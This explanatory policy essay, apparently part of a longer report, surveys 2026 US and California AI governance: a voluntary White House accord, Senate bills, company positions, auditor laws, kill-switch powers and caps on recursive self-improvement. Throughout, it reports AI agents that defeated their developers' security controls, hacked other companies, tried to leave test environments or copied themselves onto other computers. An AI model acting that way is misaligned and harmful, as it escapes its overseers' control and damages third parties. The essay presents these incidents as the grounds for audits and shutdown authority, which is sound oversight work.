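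Other laws could make parts of the accord binding without an amendment. If Tarn wrote the four layers, including a yearly outside audit, into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the California attorney general could seek a penalty if Tarn failed to follow them. Tarn could later remove the audit from its framework, but it would have to do so publicly. A federal law that overrode SB 53 would close this route to enforcement and so weaken the White House accord.

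Negligence law might also help hold developers to the accord. Six leading companies have agreed in writing that a frontier developer should have outside audits and board oversight. A person injured by a model could show that statement to a jury and ask why the developer had neither. The word "should" makes the accord easy to evade as a promise, but it would help the plaintiff show what the industry considers proper care.

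The administration could also act without Congress by making the four layers a condition of federal AI contracts. On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials that senior could press a company to keep its word, but the accord does not provide them with audit reports or let them impose penalties.

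### Binding proposals in the Senate

Several senators wanted more than an accord. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill for an AI safety board. The bill would have required developers to provide access to their models 45 days before release and report incidents by fixed deadlines. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

Unlike the federal review under Executive Order 14409, Warner's bill would have required developers to take part. Forty-five days is still short for the hardest tests, such as the laboratory studies of biological risk that Anthropic found too slow, but it is long enough to check whether an agent tries to leave a test environment.

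John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill on shutdown, the subject on which the accord gives outsiders no power. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The dispute over shutdown did not follow party lines. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, put forward a framework for federal legislation. One senator stopped each of the two bills, so their failure does not show how many senators would have voted for them.

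These efforts differ from the House's FRONTIER Act, which would combine federal duties with some preemption of state law. Arnold and Amdur (2026) wrote in December, in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, that Congress, and not just the states, must act decisively to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument supports a strong federal law, but it gives no reason to prefer the accord to state laws in the meantime, because the accord gives the federal government no control either.

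Florida's attorney general has gone to court instead. A court order can bind a company, unlike anything in the accord. But a judge can act only if there is a legal wrong, and an order normally covers only the parties to the case. Lawsuits are therefore better suited to addressing a particular company's conduct than to setting testing rules for every new model.

### What the companies themselves want

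Some of the companies that signed the accord have asked for much more than it contains. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers as they stood in early November. Four had signed the accord. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
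| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, for example assigned at random |
| OpenAI | The existing federal AI center would become the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Audits required by law |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits by established firms |
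| Microsoft | A regulator would license powerful models and the data centers that train them | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release; Meta would share partly trained models and technical staff with the government | None mentioned |

Anthropic's idea of assigning assessors at random would address the complaint about friendly auditors. If a public body drew Tarn's auditor from a qualified pool, the auditor could not win next year's contract by pleasing Tarn. Google would use established audit firms, which have reputations to protect, but they would first check whether a company followed its own process. That check is close to the Illinois audit and would not catch a company whose process was careless from the start.

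Meta is at the other end. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, its policy statement doesn't mention external audits, yet Zuckerberg said at the White House that outside auditors would examine the technology. On audits, the accord went further than Meta's own proposal. The group's disagreements probably explain why the accord is so mild. A voluntary accord needs every company to sign, and a company that rejects review before release is unlikely to have signed one that let an agency block its models.

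Zuckerberg argues against such review on the grounds that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Warner's 45 days of access would not necessarily cause such a delay, because a developer usually spends some weeks testing a finished model anyway, and the government could test it during the same weeks. Meta's offer to share partly trained models would let the government start even earlier. But a model can gain dangerous abilities late in training, so a government that had examined only an early version might miss them.

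The companies also differ on reporting and on federal preemption of state law. Anthropic would require developers to report stolen model weights within 15 days. State law covers such theft only if somebody is hurt. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry. Anthropic opposes preemption unless a federal law at least matches its own proposal, and OpenAI would leave child safety, energy and education to the states. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has called the current patchwork "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

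A company's call for regulation deserves some suspicion. Strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than the company itself, and Nolan reported in August that smaller laboratories were already unhappy about the private federal framework. A company can also ask for a law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass. But Anthropic's proposal would let officials block Anthropic's own releases, and the company has taken one voluntary step by giving METR's team the access described earlier. Amodei had offered that access before the signing, so it did not result from the accord.

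Anthropic has also asked for controls on the speed of AI progress. Amodei called for slowing frontier development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pielemeier and colleagues write that the company wants an international standards body that could control pauses. They say it also wants a treaty with China, modeled on the Cold War arms limitation agreements, to slow the process by which AI systems improve their successors.

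OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, The Next Web reported. The proposed measure was perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so laboratories would agree not to go below a set level until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

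Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that companies can calculate with little computing power. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed that stage of training after the summer's incidents, so a badly chosen limit could encourage the work that had most worried them.

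A better measure would not settle who enforces the limit. Gan's race model suggests that a voluntary pledge to respect it would not last. OpenAI's proposal would be more credible if someone other than the laboratories measured the models and could act when one exceeded the limit.

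## California's 2026 move toward mandatory audits and shutdown powers

The White House accord let companies choose their own auditors and gave no outsider the power to stop a model. On September 18, 2026, eleven days before the accord was signed, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to study mandatory outside audits and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included versions of both. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of that bill.

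By early December the study had led to recommendations and several bills, and Newsom had signed two laws about AI auditors. But no California law yet required a frontier developer to hire an auditor or allowed an official to order a dangerous model shut down.

### The September order

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom gave recent incidents and federal inaction as his two main reasons. He cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases going unnoticed for months. He wrote that action by Congress "unfortunately is not forthcoming". He added that some company leaders were asking for stricter regulation.

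Newsom also had political reasons to contrast California with Washington. Many people expect him to run for president, and he promoted the resulting recommendations in Washington as a model for legislation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These motives are a reason to read his praise of California's laws skeptically, but OpenAI itself had disclosed one of the incidents he cited, the attack on Hugging Face.

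The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- Large frontier developers would have outside evaluators working inside their laboratories.
- Outsiders would verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Every frontier model would have a kill switch, and an outside organization would keep checking that it worked.
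- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of a model.

Newsom's executive order could direct state agencies, but it placed no duties on developers. His office said in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state might have third parties write the companies' safety plans, but in the order, Newsom asked only about verifying them. An organization that wrote a plan and then audited it would be checking its own work.

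### Two laws about auditors

The week before the order, Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations with enough technical skill to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

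Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, wants an outside opinion on its pathogen test, in which 40% of novices succeeded with the model's help. A group of biologists and engineers would first apply to the state for certification. Tarn could then hire them and give them the model and test records. They might repeat part of the test, confirm the result and recommend stronger filters. A registered auditor could do a narrower job, such as checking whether Tarn had followed its published framework and reported the 40% accurately, as SB 53 requires.

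Tarn could also skip both reviews, because neither law requires them. If it did pay for the verification organization's review, it could still decline to install the filters, because the organization only makes recommendations. But ignoring that advice could count against Tarn in a later negligence lawsuit.

The laws are more useful as preparation for a mandate. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only after a delay to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 813 and AB 1405 let the state start approving auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to begin carrying out the registry law by December 1, 2027.

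An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and another for going well beyond it, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. A careful developer could have used the higher standard to distinguish itself from competitors that did only what the law required.

### The November recommendations

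The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for AI at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the federal AI Safety Institute.

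According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Under SB 53, Tarn can release its model because it set its own danger threshold at 50%. If the state required safeguards for any model that helped more than 20% of novices pass the test, Tarn would have to add them, even if its own framework didn't require them.

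The November plan is stronger than what Newsom had asked about in September because an auditor could not lower the state's minimum. His September order described checks under standards that a verification organization considered adequate, so a lenient organization could have accepted lenient standards.

Lawmakers would still have to choose the thresholds. Anthropic found its own biology thresholds hard to apply, and a state agency would get the same ambiguous test results but have less experience interpreting them. Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to cover. Newsom's office wrote that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline, which could include a startup with eight employees. But AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised a more targeted recommendation in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The recommendation would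 count a company that invested heavily in AI research as a large frontier developer even if it had little revenue, which would close the gap left by SB 53's revenue test.

The report also calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, whereas SB 53 requires no outside tests. Testing during training matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's testing environment, before any release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called this part of the report "very good" but said it leaves the legislature to decide who selects the evaluators and who pays them.

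The report would shorten the normal deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more of them. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Loss of control is hard to define. If one of Tarn's agents opens a file outside its test environment, that could be a harmless bug or the first step of an attack. A broad definition might overwhelm officials with hundreds of trivial reports, while a narrow one could repeat SB 53's mistake of excluding a serious incident because nobody was hurt.

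| | SB 53 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each developer | The state, for auditors | The state, for developers and auditors |
| Who checks | No outside check required | Approved auditors, if a developer hires them | Licensed auditors, from training onward |
| What follows a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty for skipping an audit | Auditors could lose their licenses; lawmakers would set developers' penalties |
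| Who can order a stop | No new power | No new power | State officials, in an emergency |

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Once audits become mandatory, developers will have a reason to look for an easy one. Tarn might ask two licensed organizations for proposals and receive one for a 12-week laboratory study with 100 novices and another for a two-week written test. If Tarn picks the written test because it is cheaper, faster and less likely to find anything alarming, the public gets a weaker check even though nobody has lied or paid a bribe.

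Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Even an honest auditor can feel this pressure. AB 1405's standards could exclude an auditor who owned Tarn shares, but could not easily exclude one who merely hoped for another contract.

The November report recommends licensing verification organizations and revoking the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical skill. The threat of revocation works only if officials can recognize a bad audit. They could repeat a sample of tests, or look for an organization that passes almost every model while its competitors fail several. Either method would require the state to employ people who understand the tests, and AI companies pay such people very well.

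The agency also asked lawmakers to consider having state officials assign evaluators. If Tarn couldn't choose its evaluator, an organization would gain nothing by offering it an easy test. This would go further than Illinois, which left the choice to developers. But assignment works better with a large pool. With only three qualified organizations, Tarn would keep meeting the same people, and some of them might want jobs there. Officials could also assign work to a friendly or inexpensive organization, so they would need published rules for choosing.

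Evaluators who work inside a laboratory have a similar problem. They can notice things a yearly visitor might miss, such as that nobody reads the safety alarms at weekends, but after two years of eating lunch with Tarn's engineers, they may find it harder to accuse those engineers of carelessness. Rotating evaluators would help, although each new team would need time to learn Tarn's systems.

The report includes a plan to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The service could help researchers with little money, but it would receive more funding when audits cost more, which would give the state a small reason to tolerate high prices.

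### How a shutdown order could work

Under the November report's proposals, developers would have to show that they could shut down their models, using containment procedures verified by outsiders, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 includes neither provision. As Assembly staff pointed out, even a 2025 draft that mentioned shutdown would only have required developers to disclose information about their ability to do it. SB 1047 would have required that ability, but the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown.

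Bullock had expected the kill switch recommendation to be "kind of silly" but found that it contained useful advice on how emergency powers should work. The legislature still has to write that advice into law, and several parts of the design are difficult.

According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's shutdown power would apply when a developer refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Making an order a last resort is sensible because a cooperative developer can usually act faster than an official. But the developer and the state may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose an evaluator at Tarn sees 300 agents probing a water utility's network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and Tarn's duty manager says the utility hired the company to test its defenses. An official could check the contract by phone only if someone at the utility answered.

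Bureau of AI's trade article *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials will have to judge under pressure what counts as an "emergency." It recommends that companies write down observable warning signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Lawmakers could do the same. A fixed list would let officials act quickly and give developers fair warning, but it would miss dangers nobody had imagined. The statute could therefore let a duty officer act on the listed signs and require a more senior official to approve an order issued for any other reason.

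**Who decides.** AB 1, the main bill that follows the report, would give the power to the Office of Emergency Services. The office already receives incident reports under SB 53 and could act without waiting for a judge. But it would need specialist staff, because judging an AI system's behavior is different from responding to a wildfire. They might come from a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the bill's provisions.

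**The scope of an order.** AB 1 would let the office suspend a model's training, use or release. Keeping these options separate could prevent needless damage. If the danger came from an unreleased model in Tarn's laboratory, officials could stop that model and let customers keep using the older one. A complete shutdown makes more sense if the released model is attacking other computers.

A hospital might rely on Tarn's model to sort urgent messages from patients. An immediate shutdown could delay treatment, while an exemption for hospitals would leave copies of a dangerous model running. Preparation is the better solution. Bureau of AI advises companies that use other developers' models to document who can disable each system, how long that takes and what stops working as a result, and then to run a drill. A drill at Tarn could give the state the same information. For example, Tarn might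 believe it could stop every copy in ten minutes, then discover before an emergency that one was still running in a rented data center after six hours.

If Tarn has its headquarters in San Francisco, an order could require its managers to stop copies of its model on servers in Texas or Norway, because the managers are in California and control those servers. An order against a developer based abroad might only stop its sales in the state. No order to Tarn could retrieve weights that had been stolen or downloaded by the public, or stop a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers. For these cases, the recommendations on early testing and fast incident reports are more useful than the kill switch.

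Congress could give a federal official wider reach. On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would include a targeted emergency power to stop models that posed a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs described it as a minimum that states could exceed. A state power would still be useful if federal officials were slow or unwilling to act, but companies would need to know whose order to follow if state and federal officials disagreed.

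A mistaken shutdown order could cost Tarn, which earns $600 million a year, about $1.6 million in revenue for each day offline, and its customers might lose more. But if a court had to approve the order first, a fast-moving attack could finish before the hearing. A reasonable compromise would let the order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Officials would also have to give Tarn written reasons. The Commerce Department published no written reasons when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June.

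### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most novel recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The worry is that each generation could build the next faster than people could test it. SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but gives no official the power to slow that use. The November report would also make developers disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI research.

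Newsom's office described the recommendation as a power to set a cap, while Bullock described it as a ban. Lawmakers will have to choose between the two and decide which processes the definition covers. If a Tarn engineer reads a one-page summary and clicks "approve" before each new training run, the process has some human input, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude it. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came while people were still doing much of the research, so a rule that applied only when no people were involved might take effect too late.

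Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 27, would regulate computing power, which avoids some of this argument. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided computing power among research and development, reducing risks and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these "speed limits".

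A weakness of limiting research to a share of a company's chips is that the company can raise the limit by buying more chips. If Tarn has 100,000 chips and may use 30% of them for research, it can use 30,000. If it then buys another 100,000 to serve customers, it may use 60,000 for research. The same limit would be much harsher on a new laboratory with no customers, since research is nearly all it does. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz cites, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about such caps.

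A minimum share for safety might also do little by itself. In Gan's race model, requiring one helped much less than a shared limit on research did, so the bill's powers to restrict and delay research probably matter more than its safety minimum. Those powers are also the most likely to provoke opposition. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, acknowledges that it could seriously slow progress and that critics will have some very good objections to its main provisions.

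### Objections and replies

Some developers will object that California could slow down American companies while foreign competitors continue. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has already made that argument about federal review before release. Becker answers that the country will not win the race by building systems that nobody can understand or control. This is a good argument for shutting down a model that is breaking into other people's computers, but a weaker one for a limit that holds back safe and dangerous research alike. SB 27 could also affect competition every month, whereas an emergency shutdown power would rarely do so.

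Critics are also likely to object that strict rules protect the largest companies, which can afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in both bills apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is persuasive for limits on research but less so for audits, since a fixed fee is a bigger burden for a smaller developer. AB 1 would also lower the size threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would cover models trained with a tenth as much computing. This would improve the chances of catching an efficient but dangerous model, though the burden on smaller laboratories would depend on which duties applied to each company.

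Companies might also say that existing law is enough. The week the report appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If Bonta wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their own agents. But the lawsuit came about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and even a large award cannot undo a break-in. Bonta evidently considers lawsuits insufficient, because he is also sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27.

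The power to shut down a widely used model also raises civil-liberties concerns. Millions of people may use the same chatbot to write, translate or look for information. A governor who disliked its answers about an election could call them a threat to public safety and have it shut down a week before the vote. The law could make this much harder by narrowly limiting the grounds for a shutdown, for example to preventing mass casualties, major cyberattacks or a loss of control. Quick court review would help too. A secret process would make abuse easier, because users would know only that their chatbot had stopped working.

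Privacy is a less obvious problem. Evaluators inside a laboratory might read customers' conversations while looking for signs of misuse, including medical questions or messages to a lawyer. They could usually use test conversations instead, or records from which the developer had removed names. Lawmakers should also bar evaluators from giving the police private messages they come across, unless officials follow the normal legal process.

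Companies have not opposed the recommendations as a group. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's earlier working group on AI, said the company was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI personally supports both AB 1 and SB 27, though this does not commit OpenAI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said governments would need to legislate the limits of safe development in 2027 because industry standards "aren't enough on their own". The companies' comments on the detailed bills will be better evidence of their positions, because supporting a principle is easier than accepting a particular limit on their own research.

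### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Lawmakers introduced the bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which she calls the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to require developers to assess and deal with severe risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would check large developers. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in its text.

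Mowshowitz describes a stricter proposal, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that senators want a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature will begin its main work on January 4, 2027. AVERI had urged Governor Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, arguing that the technology would keep advancing before the regular session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with lawmakers on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

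Becerra's support removes one obstacle, since Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047. But the bills could still lose their strictest provisions, as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act did. Congress could also override parts of a new California law. For now, Newsom's order has left only two deadlines in place, both in 2027, for approving and registering auditors.
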